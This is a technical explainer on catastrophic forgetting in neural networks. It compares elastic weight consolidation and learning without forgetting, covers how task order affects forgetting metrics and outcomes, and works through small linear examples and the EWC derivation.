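# Elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting compared across task orders

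## Forgetting in sequential training and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose, quickly and almost completely, what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and learning without forgetting (LwF) are two well-known methods for reducing it. Both add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that learning a new task does less damage to old ones. Researchers usually compare newer methods with one or both. How well such a method works can depend on task order, which whoever deploys the model seldom gets to choose. A good score in one order therefore overstates a method's value if the method fails in another.

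Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, using simple arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two, and kept testing it on the ones. Within five trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. After five more trials they were down to 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none right.

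The network forgets the first task because both tasks share one set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training on the second task moves those weights to wherever that task's loss is lowest, and that loss does not measure performance on the first. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that the same network learns both tasks if it sees their examples mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, but they do not.

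### Tasks, baselines and defences

*A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) uses "task" to mean a separate phase of training on a new batch of data, which may bring new classes, a new domain or a new kind of output. A task order is the sequence in which a model is trained on a fixed set of tasks. Three tasks can be ordered in 6 ways, four in 24 and five in 120.

Nearly every comparison uses two baselines. The lower baseline is sequential fine-tuning, which trains one model on each task in turn with no defence against forgetting. The other is joint training, which uses all the tasks' data at once and gives an approximate upper limit. The gap between them depends on the training schedule. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a network on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle.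 With one pass through each task's data, sequential fine-tuning ended at 53% average accuracy and training on the shuffled data of all tasks at 83%. With five passes, sequential fine-tuning fell to 43% and shuffled training rose to 89%, so the longer training made forgetting worse.

Methods can score below sequential fine-tuning or above joint training, so neither baseline is a strict bound. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) ran LwF on ten tasks of digits with scrambled pixels. In one of their test settings, LwF scored 69.8%, while sequential fine-tuning scored 81.8%. In *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, Wang, Liang and Peng (2025) fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on five kinds of task. Training on all five at once gave an average of 6.58 on their normalised score, and training in successive stages, with the tasks grouped at random, gave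 6.70. The margin is small, but staged training scored higher on all four models they tried.

Between floor and ceiling every method faces a trade-off that the field calls the stability–plasticity dilemma. A model with frozen weights forgets nothing and learns nothing, while a model free to change every weight learns the new task and may wreck the old ones. De Lange and colleagues sort the defences into three families:

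- Penalty terms make certain changes costly during training. EWC penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for earlier tasks, and LwF penalises changes to the model's old outputs, measured on the new task's inputs.
- Replay mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into the training of new ones.
- Separate parameters give each task weights of its own, which later tasks leave alone.

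The categories of methods overlap a little. Van de Ven and Tolias classify LwF as replay because they see it as rehearsing the new inputs with labels from the old model.

### The accuracy table

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure what a model retains and forgets by testing it on every task each time it finishes training on one. The results form a square table, where a(i,j) is the accuracy on task i after training on task j. The T tasks are numbered in the order of training. (Papers differ on which index comes first.) The made-up example below has three tasks, each a choice between two answers, so an untrained model scores about 50%.

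| | After training task 1 | After training task 2 | After training task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on task 1 | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| Accuracy on task 2 | 58 | 92 | 75 |
| Accuracy on task 3 | 51 | 56 | 90 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last column:

average accuracy = [a(1,T) + a(2,T) + … + a(T,T)] / T

In the example that is (60 + 75 + 90) / 3 = 75.

Forgetting is the drop from an earlier score to the final one. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, take the earlier score to be the task's peak:

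forgetting of task i = (highest a(i,j) for any j before T) − a(i,T)

The score on Task 1 peaked at 95 and ended at 60, a loss of 35 points. The score on Task 2 fell from 92 to 75, a loss of 17 points. The mean loss for these two tasks is 26 points. The mean excludes Task 3 because no training followed it, so its peak and final scores are both 90.

Backward transfer, the measure that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use, starts from the score just after the model learned the task, and subtracts in the other direction:

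backward transfer of task i = a(i,T) − a(i,i)

Its mean over the first two tasks is −26, the same size as forgetting, because both tasks happened to peak right after training. A task can also peak later. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task whose accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages. Forgetting is 0.3 when measured from the peak, but 0.2 when measured from the first score, which ignores the brief improvement at the second stage. Both versions are still in use. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports both, with the sign of backward transfer flipped so that a higher number is worse. Papers also differ in the divisor. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), on models that learn by trial and reward, averages the drop over all tasks including the last, which would turn the 26 above into 17.3.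 Forgetting figures from two papers are therefore hard to compare without checking the reference score, the sign and the divisor.

Forward transfer has two different definitions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compare accuracy on a task just before the model trains on it with the accuracy of an untrained network. In the made-up table, that gives 58 − 50 = 8 for task 2 and 56 − 50 = 6 for task 3, so earlier training appears to help. The language-processing survey *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022) instead compares accuracy just after training on the task with the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone. If such models reach 93 on task 2 and 94 on task 3, forward transfer is −1 and −4, and earlier training appears to hurt. This second definition is closer to what most people would mean by forward transfer, which is how much earlier training helps or hinders learning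 a later task. Work on reinforcement learning often uses the area between two learning curves instead, which also reflects how fast the model learns.

None of these measures is sufficient alone. Van de Ven and colleagues note that a model scoring 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as one scoring 100% and 0%, although the first model has forgotten everything and the second has learned nothing new. A method can also forget little but have lower average accuracy. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained the language model BERT on four text tasks in one order. Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights lost 19.9 points per earlier task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, lost only 0.6 points but had a final average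 accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The table's arithmetic explains why. If forgetting counts from the moment the model learned each task, then

average accuracy just after learning = final average accuracy + forgetting × (T − 1) / T

On Pandey's four tasks, ordinary fine-tuning must have reached about 79% when it learned each one, and LoRA about 60%, so LoRA had little to forget. The best EWC setting lost 15.5 points and finished at 67.0%, which implies about 79% at the time of learning. Pandey ran EWC with different random seeds and does not treat this as a matched comparison, but on these figures EWC learned about as much as ordinary fine-tuning and kept somewhat more of it.

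Measured forgetting also depends on when the model is tested. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), a model that handles both images and text averaged 0.76 on a set of held-out tasks. Training on a counting task cut that to 0.63, and training on the next task, questions about pathology images, brought it back to 0.74. Measured forgetting was therefore 13 points after the counting task but 2 points one task later. The score also rebounded in another task order, after a different task. Some apparent forgetting thus leaves the skill recoverable, and a score taken only at the end depends partly on which task came last.

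### What the model knows at test time

Three kinds of test can produce the same table. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) separates them by whether the model knows which task an input belongs to. Its standard example splits the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, such as 0 and 1, then 2 and 3.

In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task each image comes from, so for an image from the first pair it only has to choose between 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, the model is not told the task and does not need to know it, because every task has the same possible answers, such as even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the model must work out the task as well, because it has to choose among all ten digits. This includes telling apart digits such as 1 and 2, which it never saw together in training.

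These settings differ greatly in difficulty. On the split digits, the floor falls from 84% to 60% to 20%, and 20% is about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits. A result from one setting is therefore weak evidence about another.

Task-incremental learning also needs a stricter baseline than sequential fine-tuning. Because the task's identity is given, a model can use a separate small network for each task and forget nothing. On a sequence of ten image tasks, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias found that EWC reached 76.3%, well above the 61.4% for sequential fine-tuning but slightly below the 76.8% for separate networks with the same total number of weights.

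### Comparing across task orders

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, found that reordering the same tasks significantly changes how much a network forgets. To isolate that effect, a comparison has to change only the order and hold fixed the tasks and their data, the network, the amount of training per task, the test setting, and the rules for choosing settings such as penalty strength (how much weight keeping old tasks gets relative to learning the new one). Many experiments that average over random orders control these factors less strictly. In the 2022 digit experiments, for example, each new random seed paired the digits differently, so the tasks changed along with their order.

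Chance is the other complication, because two runs in the same order also end differently. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, split the variance of a score accordingly:

total variance = average variance between runs of the same order + variance between the mean scores of different orders

Repeating a single task order measures only the chance variation between runs, while running each order once mixes that variation with the effect of order. Li and colleagues ran all 24 orders of four traffic-forecasting tasks three times each, using sequential fine-tuning and three methods that store old examples. The ranking of the four methods was exactly reversed between two orders that differed only in their last two tasks. Li and colleagues traced the reversal mainly to chance differences on the first task, which both orders shared.

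Order spread is the difference between a method's best and worst results over the task orders tested. If a method's average accuracy is 75, 81 and 70 in three orders (made-up figures again), its order spread is 11 points. The traffic study measured the error on each task just after the network learned it. Averaged over tasks and methods, this error ranged from 0.97 to 6.92 metres depending on the order, a spread of 5.95 metres. The methods' averages over all orders differed by only 0.62 metres. Most of the spread came from orders that began with the smallest task, which the untrained network could not learn properly.

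When that small task came first, its error started at about 21.5 metres and later fell to about 1 metre, so its backward transfer looked very good. But its final error was about 1 metre wherever it came in the sequence, so the apparent gain in retention reflected the high initial error. Variation in forgetting or backward transfer across task orders is therefore hard to interpret without the final scores.

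Order spread can also hide what happens to individual tasks. If a model always scores 100% on its latest task and 0% on the one before, its average accuracy over two tasks is 50% in either order. The order spread is therefore zero, even though reversing the order moves each task's accuracy between 0% and 100%. Order-normalised performance disparity reveals these changes by comparing each task's final accuracy over several random orders. *Benchmarking Sensitivity of Continual Graph Learning for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2024) takes this measure from earlier work by Yoon and colleagues.

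A small spread across task orders is desirable only if the scores are high, since a method that fails in every order also has a small spread. The spread is best compared with that of sequential fine-tuning over the same orders. If scores vary by 20 points with fine-tuning and by 5 with the method being tested, the method has removed much of the dependence on order. A spread over three orders is not comparable with one over 24, because adding orders can widen the range but never narrow it.

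## How task order changes plain sequential fine-tuning

The baseline score from plain sequential fine-tuning changes with task order, even in a model with two weights. A method for reducing forgetting can therefore score the same in two orders but look strong in one and weak in the other.

### A worked example with three tasks

A linear model with two weights can be drawn as a point on a plane. The points that solve a given task perfectly form a straight line. In this example, the lines for three tasks lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and cross at one point, which solves all three. In linear regression, gradient descent run to convergence on one task moves the weights to the nearest point on that task's line.

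Suppose the model has just learned the 0-degree task and is one unit from the common point. In the order 0, 45, 90, training on the 45-degree task reduces the distance to 0.71 units, and training on the 90-degree task reduces it to 0.5. In the order 0, 90, 45, the nearest point on the 90-degree line is the common point, so training on the 90-degree task moves the model there, and training on the 45-degree task changes nothing.

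Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, explain this with Pythagoras' theorem. Each step meets the new line at a right angle, so

(new distance to the common point)² = (old distance)² − (length of the step)²

Longer steps therefore make more progress, and steps are longest between lines at a wide angle. A step between lines at an angle θ multiplies the distance to the common point by cos θ, which is 0.71 for 45 degrees and 0 for 90 degrees. If the model always starts on its first line, one unit from the common point, four of the six task orders reach that point. The two orders with the 45-degree task in the middle end half a unit away from it.

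Gradual change is even worse. When the model learns ten lines in sequence, spaced 10 degrees apart from 0 to 90, it ends 0.87 units from the point they share and equally far from the nearest solution to the first task.

The example assumes that a common solution exists, which is plausible for a network with far more weights than training examples, but not for tasks that require different answers to the same input. It also ignores performance on unseen data and tracks distance to the common point rather than error. At half a unit from that point, the squared distances to the three lines add up to 0.375 on the 90-degree line but only 0.25 on the 45-degree line, because the 45-degree line is close to both of the others. So it helps to finish on a task that resembles the rest, even when the distance to the common point is the same.

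### Reordering tasks in real networks

Bell and Lawrence began with synthetic images of stripes, where they could control how the tasks differed. In each set of three tasks, the second differed from the first only in the orientation of the stripes, and the third differed from the first only in their spacing. They trained small networks on 21 such sets, without any method to reduce forgetting, and then repeated the training with the last two tasks swapped. Ending on the task with shifted spacing led to 0.11 more average forgetting (on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1) and 0.06 lower average accuracy than ending on the task with shifted orientation. The correct label depended only on spacing.

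Bell and Lawrence trained on 14 sets of six tasks, twice in the same order with different random seeds and once in a new order, to separate the effect of order from chance. A new seed changed average forgetting by about 0.005, and a new order changed it by significantly more. They used pilot runs to choose sample sizes that gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect, then discarded the pilot data. They also tightened the significance threshold to account for multiple comparisons.

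The researchers then tested whether the distances between tasks predict a good order. They expected the least forgetting from the shortest path through the tasks, which keeps similar tasks next to each other. But on 20 sets of stripe tasks with known differences, the longest path had 0.056 less forgetting than the shortest.

Real image tasks come with no known distance, so Bell and Lawrence computed one from the loss:

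distance from task j to task k = gᵀHg

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of task j's loss and g is the gradient of task k's loss, both computed on a network that has learned only task j. The product is large if task j's loss curves sharply in the direction in which training on task k would first push the weights. The distance from j to k can differ from the distance from k to j.

The table shows how much average forgetting changed on the longest path by this measure. In each image task, a network had to tell two classes apart. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Stars mark significant differences.

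| Data | Task sets | Tasks per set | Longest path against shortest | Longest path against random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 17 | not stated | −0.065* | −0.021 |
| MNIST | 10 | 5 | −0.098* | −0.053* |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 | −0.105* | −0.043 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | 10 | −0.035* | −0.026 |

(Bell and Lawrence's text gives the CIFAR-10 difference as −0.011, but −0.105 fits the other numbers in their table.)

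The longest path beat the shortest every time, but it clearly beat a random order only on MNIST. The test is not very powerful with 10 to 18 task sets, and a random path can be almost as long as the longest. The effect was also smaller on CIFAR-100. Bell and Lawrence attribute this to the longer sequences, though the data differed too.

### Why dissimilar neighbours might help

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived an exact formula for expected forgetting in linear regression. Their model has p weights and n training examples per task, with p larger than n. Every task has its own true weights, and the error on a task is the squared distance between the model's weights and the true ones. If all the true weight vectors have the same length, order affects forgetting only through the squared distance between each pair of tasks,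 multiplied by a coefficient for their positions i and j:

c(i,j) = (1 − r) × (r^(T−i) − r^(j−i) + r^(T−j)), where r = 1 − n/p

With four tasks and half as many examples as weights (r = 0.5), the coefficient is −0.06 for the first two tasks, 0.13 for tasks 2 and 3, 0.19 for tasks 1 and 3, and 0.5 for any pair that includes the last task. A large difference between the first two tasks therefore slightly reduces forgetting, while an equally large difference between the last task and an earlier one increases it substantially. Lin and colleagues conclude that dissimilar tasks should be adjacent and early in the sequence.

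For two tasks each of two kinds, A and B, they proved that the alternating order ABAB minimises forgetting. If the squared distance between the kinds is 1, the weighted distances add up to 1.06 for ABAB, 1.13 for ABBA and 1.31 for AABB. But their formula for final error gives the same average for all three orders. The alternating order forgets less only because the model initially learns the tasks less well. The negative term in the coefficient, −r^(j−i), comes from the error on a task just after training on it, which the definition of forgetting subtracts.

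The task order that minimizes forgetting can differ from the one that minimizes final error. If one task differs from all the others, forgetting is lowest when that task comes somewhere between second place and the middle of the sequence, but final error is lowest when it comes first.

The formula assumes that every input feature is independent random noise from the same bell curve in every task, and that the model fits each training set perfectly. Lin and colleagues also tried a five-layer network on MNIST, with 200 training images per task and three random seeds. In all three of their task sets, one of the two alternating orders had the least forgetting. When one task differed from five identical ones, it caused the least forgetting if it came in the first half of the sequence. These sequences repeat the same tasks, so alternating also gives the network a later review of each kind. The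 test of order measured only forgetting, so it does not show whether the networks ended up more accurate.

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, avoid this problem by analysing final error. In their linear model, a few hidden factors generate both the inputs and the correct outputs, and tasks can resemble each other in either. The expected final error, summed over tasks, is

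final error = ‖S^(1/2) (I + U)^(−1) Uᵀ‖²

The matrix S holds the similarities between the tasks' outputs, I is the identity matrix, and U holds the similarity of each task's inputs to those of later tasks only. Reordering the tasks changes U and therefore the error. For tasks that are all roughly equally similar, Li and Hiratani split the effect of order into two factors:

- Position in the sequence. Unusual tasks should come early and typical ones late, provided the tasks are positively correlated on average.
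- Distance within the sequence. Neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar, which matches Bell and Lawrence's longest path.

A chain of three tasks shows why both factors matter. Suppose the input similarity is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C, with identical output similarities. An untrained model has a total error of 3. The formula gives a final error of 0.20 for the order ABC and 0.07 for ACB. The order BAC also puts the dissimilar tasks A and C next to each other, but it starts with the typical task, B, and its final error is 0.20, no better than ABC. In a chain of five tasks, Li and Hiratani found about a sevenfold difference in error between the best and worst of the 120 orders, and following the chain from one end to the other was among the worst.

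They tested both rules on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. To estimate similarity, they trained a network on one task and measured its error on another. For each dataset, they built 100 sets of five two-class tasks and compared the rules with 30 random orders per set. Both rules gave higher average accuracy than random orders, and putting typical tasks last helped slightly more than separating similar ones. This is stronger evidence than Bell and Lawrence's curvature tests because it covers more task sets and measures final accuracy. However, the networks were small, each sequence had only five short tasks, and the rules require data from every task in advance.

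### When choosing the most different task fails

Finding the best task order requires searching through every possible order, while a greedy rule picks one task at a time. Tsipory and colleagues studied two greedy rules for linear regression. One picks the task that would move the weights furthest, and the other picks the task with the highest current error. Both rules beat random orders on 50 artificial regression tasks.

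They also beat random orders on 50 two-class tasks from CIFAR-100, with only a linear layer trained on top of a pretrained network. Choosing by current error worked about as well with 1% of the data. But that experiment included a penalty that pulled the weights towards their previous values, so it did not test plain fine-tuning.

Greedy orders have theoretical support when each task leaves only one direction of the weights undetermined, as in the three-line example. Tsipory and colleagues proved that the average error over T tasks is then at most 1/(eT), where e is about 2.72 and the error is normalised to the size of the problem. The greedy rule of moving furthest also comes fairly close to the best possible order. If the best order ends at 0.01 of the starting distance from the common solution, this rule ends at 0.1 or less.

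Both rules can fail on tasks that leave more directions open. For any number of tasks from 29 up, Tsipory and colleagues constructed a set on which the greedy orders end with a normalised error of at least about 1/8. In a demonstration with 999 tasks, the error rose slowly during training, and the model forgot almost everything it had learned. Random orders cannot fail like this in the long run, because their expected error is at most 13/√k after k tasks. This bound is loose, though, and drops below 1/8 only after about 10,800 tasks.

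Letting the greedy rule return to earlier tasks prevents the failure, because its error must then shrink as training continues. Starting with greedy choices and switching to random ones once the steps become small also prevents it. In the experiments on artificial data, this mixed approach did better than random orders but worse than greedy ones.

### Earlier tasks and the score on the last one

In *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how earlier tasks affect performance on a later one. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on program code, on four tasks: finding similar programs, detecting security flaws, repairing bugs, and translating between Java and C#. They ran all 60 possible sequences of two, three or four tasks, each with ten splits of the data. They scored only the last task in each sequence, so the experiment measures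 forward transfer, not forgetting.

Training on earlier tasks raised the last task's score by up to 6% or lowered it by up to 4%, compared with training on the last task alone. Training on repair first raised translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, from 70.9 to 74.2. Training on translation first lowered repair's score from 79.6 to 76.8. The two tasks shared a decoder, the part of the model that writes the output. A model trained on only one of them started with a random decoder, which probably explains some of the benefit to translation, but not the harm to repair.

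Much of the variation came from which tasks the model had seen rather than from their order. The six four-task sequences that end in translation score between 73.9 and 74.6, and the six that end in repair score between 77.3 and 78.1. Chen and colleagues tested each sequence against training on the last task alone but did not test the sequences against each other, so differences this small may be due to chance.

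An order that hurts a task when data is plentiful may help it when data is scarce. With only 1,000 repair examples, training on the full translation data first raised the repair score from 63.0 to 77.2.

### Where the results conflict

Most of this work favours placing dissimilar tasks next to each other, but *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) reaches a more mixed conclusion for models that see each example only once. It derives upper bounds on forgetting for convex losses, which have no poor local minima for training to get stuck in. The bounds favour keeping similar tasks apart if the losses are strongly curved and each task has enough data, and putting them close together otherwise. The threshold between these cases depends on a factor of 4 that comes from the method of proof, so it may not mark a real change in how models behave. Upper bounds also cannot show which order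 actually causes less forgetting.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in goals. Tsipory and colleagues note that placing similar tasks next to each other can be better if the model has to perform well during training, because each new task then starts from a lower error. Placing dissimilar tasks next to each other does more to improve average performance over all tasks at the end of training.

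Similarity may also matter less than other features of the tasks, such as the size of the first one in the traffic-forecasting experiments. Li and colleagues found that the choice of first task accounted for 90% to 99% of the order effect, both on backward transfer and on error just after learning. The order of the remaining tasks mattered about as much as chance. De Lange and colleagues judged the effect of order insignificant in their image experiments.

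### Why the theory may not carry over to EWC and LwF

These theories describe models that are free to move to the nearest solution of each new task. A penalty changes where the models end up, so it can change which task orders work well.

In the three-line example, let the two weights be the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The 0-degree task depends only on the vertical weight, so after training on it, EWC holds that weight in place and leaves the horizontal one free. On the 45-degree task, only the common solution satisfies both the new task and the penalty. The order 0, 45, 90 therefore reaches the common solution with EWC, while without EWC it ended half a unit away.

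Starting with the 45-degree task has the opposite result. Both weights matter equally to that task, so EWC pulls each one back towards its old value, even though moving them together along the line would do no harm. The order 45, 0, 90 reaches the common solution with plain fine-tuning, but not with EWC at any penalty strength above zero.

If the three tasks share one output, LwF instead penalizes changes to the old outputs on the new task's inputs, which are exactly what the new task needs to change. The penalty then only shortens each step, which slows progress towards the common point. However, LwF normally gives each task its own output layer, which has no equivalent in the example.

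The best penalty strength can also depend on task order. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, analysed two linear tasks with a penalty on weight changes. The penalty strength that best preserved the first task depended on how similar they were. A strength that suits one order may therefore be too weak or too strong for another that places different tasks next to each other.

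A small experiment suggests that task order can still matter when training includes a regularisation penalty. In *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), the order of broad and fine-grained categories affected forgetting more than the choice of regularisation method did. Learning the broad categories first reduced forgetting in ResNet-18, a standard image network, but increased it in a simpler network. The evidence is weak because the experiment used a single random seed and the two orders also differed in how the output layer was set up for the second task.

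## How elastic weight consolidation works

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced EWC and compared its penalty to a set of springs. A spring anchors each weight to its old value, and the springs on important weights are stiffer. The method relies on large networks having many weight settings that solve the old task about equally well, so that one of them probably solves the new task too.

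### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as inference about the weights, θ. Let A and B stand for the data of two tasks. Bayes' rule, in logarithms, gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A)

The left side is the plausibility of a weight setting given both datasets. On the right, log p(B | θ) is minus the training loss on task B, which needs only the new data. The last term is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect which weights are best. The remaining term, log p(θ | A), contains everything the first dataset implies about the weights. Storing this function exactly would allow A's data to be discarded without losing any of that information, but no practical network can do this, so EWC approximates the function in three steps.

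First, EWC replaces the function with a bowl. Training on A ends at weights θ*_A, where the loss is at a minimum and its slope is zero. Close to that point,

−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ*_A) + constant

where the matrix H holds the second derivatives, which describe how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. A quadratic log-probability belongs to a Gaussian distribution, and statisticians call this step the Laplace approximation.

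Next, EWC replaces H with the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) explains that this assumes the network fits task A almost perfectly. In that case, H is roughly the Fisher information matrix times the number of training examples, plus a term from the prior over the weights. EWC drops the prior term and replaces the number of examples with an adjustable penalty strength, λ.

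Finally, EWC keeps only the diagonal of the matrix. The full matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, and the diagonal has a million. The price is that EWC judges each weight on its own and ignores how changes to two weights might cancel out. The loss for task B is then

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

The sum runs over all the weights, and F_i is the Fisher information for weight i:

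F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)², computed at θ*_A

The average is over inputs x from task A and labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. If a network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.9, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the network's score for that class is 0.1 when the label is that class and −0.9 when it is the other. The average square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. F_i for this input is 0.09 times the square of the score's derivative with respect to weight i. A weight that has no effect on the score has a Fisher value of zero, so EWC does not penalize changes to it.

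Suppose a weight θ is at 0 after task A, and the loss on task B is ½(θ − 1)², so plain fine-tuning would move it to 1. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty stops it at 1/(1 + F). An important weight with F = 9 moves only to 0.1, while an unimportant one with F = 0.1 moves to 0.91.

### The algorithm and its cost

EWC changes ordinary training very little:

1. Train on the first task as usual.
2. Save a copy of the weights, then go through the task's data once more to compute F_i for every weight.
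3. Train on the next task with the penalty, which adds λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i) to the gradient of each weight.
4. Return to step 2 when that task ends.

The added gradient works like weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks weights towards zero, except that it pulls each weight towards its old value. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) explains that computing the Fisher values takes one forward and one backward pass per training example, and that EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, the old value and the Fisher value. An exact Fisher calculation takes more computation because it needs a separate gradient for every possible label.

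A very strong penalty can make training unstable. With plain gradient descent, the penalty alone makes a weight overshoot its old value by more at every step if the learning rate times λF_i is above 2. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty strength λ of 10,000, this happens to any weight with a Fisher value F_i above 0.2. This limits the usable penalty strength, regardless of how much protection the old tasks need.

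### Why the order of two tasks matters

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whatever order the datasets come in, because it multiplies the prior probability of the weights by the likelihood of each dataset, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) note this property in *Progress & Compress*. EWC's results can therefore depend on task order only because EWC approximates this calculation or because training stops at different solutions.

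The diagonal approximation is enough to cause a difference, as it did in the example with three lines. The size of the difference is easy to calculate for a model with two weights and these losses:

L_A = ½ θᵀHθ, with H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

L_B = ½ |θ − (1, 0)|²

Task A is best solved at (0, 0), and task B at (1, 0). The off-diagonal entry of 0.9 means that raising one weight harms task A much less if the other falls at the same time. In this example, λ = 1, and the exact curvature of each loss replaces the Fisher information.

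In the order A, B, training on A ends at (0, 0). The diagonal of H is (1, 1), so EWC penalises both weights equally and misses the cheap direction. Training on B then minimises

½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½θ₂² + ½θ₁² + ½θ₂²

which is lowest at (0.5, 0). The loss there is 0.125 on each task, or 0.25 in total.

When the model learns B before A, training on B ends at (1, 0). Task B's curvature has no off-diagonal entries, so the penalty reproduces L_B exactly, and adding it to L_A gives the function that joint training would minimise. The model ends at about (0.627, −0.282), with a total loss of 0.187. The second weight is now negative, which offsets much of the loss that the first weight adds on task A.

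| Training | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, A then B | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning, B then A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| EWC, A then B | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| EWC, B then A | (0.627, −0.282) | 0.077 | 0.109 | 0.187 |
| Joint training | (0.627, −0.282) | 0.077 | 0.109 | 0.187 |

EWC beats fine-tuning in both task orders, but its total loss depends on the order, while fine-tuning's does not. Tuning the penalty strength cannot remove this difference between orders, because in the order A, B, every penalty strength leaves the second weight at zero. With that weight at zero, the lowest total loss the model can reach is 0.25. Storing the full matrix H would remove the difference.

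Real networks add two more sources of order dependence. First, their losses are not quadratic, so the quadratic penalty approximates the old task's loss well only near the old weights, and a new task that needs large changes moves the network out of that region. Second, their losses have many minima. The first task largely determines which one the network settles in, and the penalty then keeps the weights near it during later training.

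### A third task: separate penalties or one

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed to handle a third task, C, by keeping the network close to both old solutions. They mention that this could take the form of two penalties or of one combined quadratic. In the version with separate penalties, the loss is

L_C(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_A,i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)² + (λ/2) Σ F_B,i (θ_i − θ*_B,i)²

Huszár objects that this counts task A twice. Training on B already included the penalty for A, so θ*_B is a compromise between the two tasks, and a spring anchored there protects both. Repeating the Laplace approximation after task B gives a single penalty, centred on the latest weights:

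L_C(θ) + (λ/2) Σ (F_A,i + F_B,i)(θ_i − θ*_B,i)²

An example with one weight again shows the difference. Tasks A, B and C have their best values at 0, 1 and 2, each with a curvature of 1. Joint training ends at 1, with a total loss of 1.00. When the tasks are learned in the order A, B, C, EWC reaches 0 after A and 0.5 after B. After C, it reaches (0 + 0.5 + 2)/3 = 0.83 with separate penalties, and (0.5 + 0.5 + 2)/3 = 1, the joint optimum, with one running penalty. The separate penalties give task A half of the influence on the final weight, task B a sixth and task C a third.

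With separate penalties, the total loss is 1.17 when task B comes last and 1.04 in the other orders. With the running penalty, it is 1.00 in all six orders. So part of EWC's order dependence can come from the choice of penalty rather than from the diagonal approximation, which is exact when there is only one weight.

Huszár points out that a larger penalty strength for later tasks can partly offset this bias, so researchers who tune the strengths automatically may never notice it.

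Schwarz and colleagues turned the running penalty into a method called online EWC. It keeps one set of Fisher values, F*, and updates it after each task:

F* ← γF* + F_new

The factor γ is below 1, so the influence of old tasks fades. The penalty for the next task is weighted by γF* and centred on the latest weights. With γ = 0.95, the first of 50 tasks contributes only 8% of its original Fisher values when the last one begins. Schwarz and colleagues consider this fading useful, because a network of fixed size eventually has to forget something.

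They compared the two versions on 50 alphabets from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, with one alphabet per task. The table gives mean accuracy over all tasks and its standard deviation over five random task orders. In the five-pass runs, the network went through the whole sequence five times.

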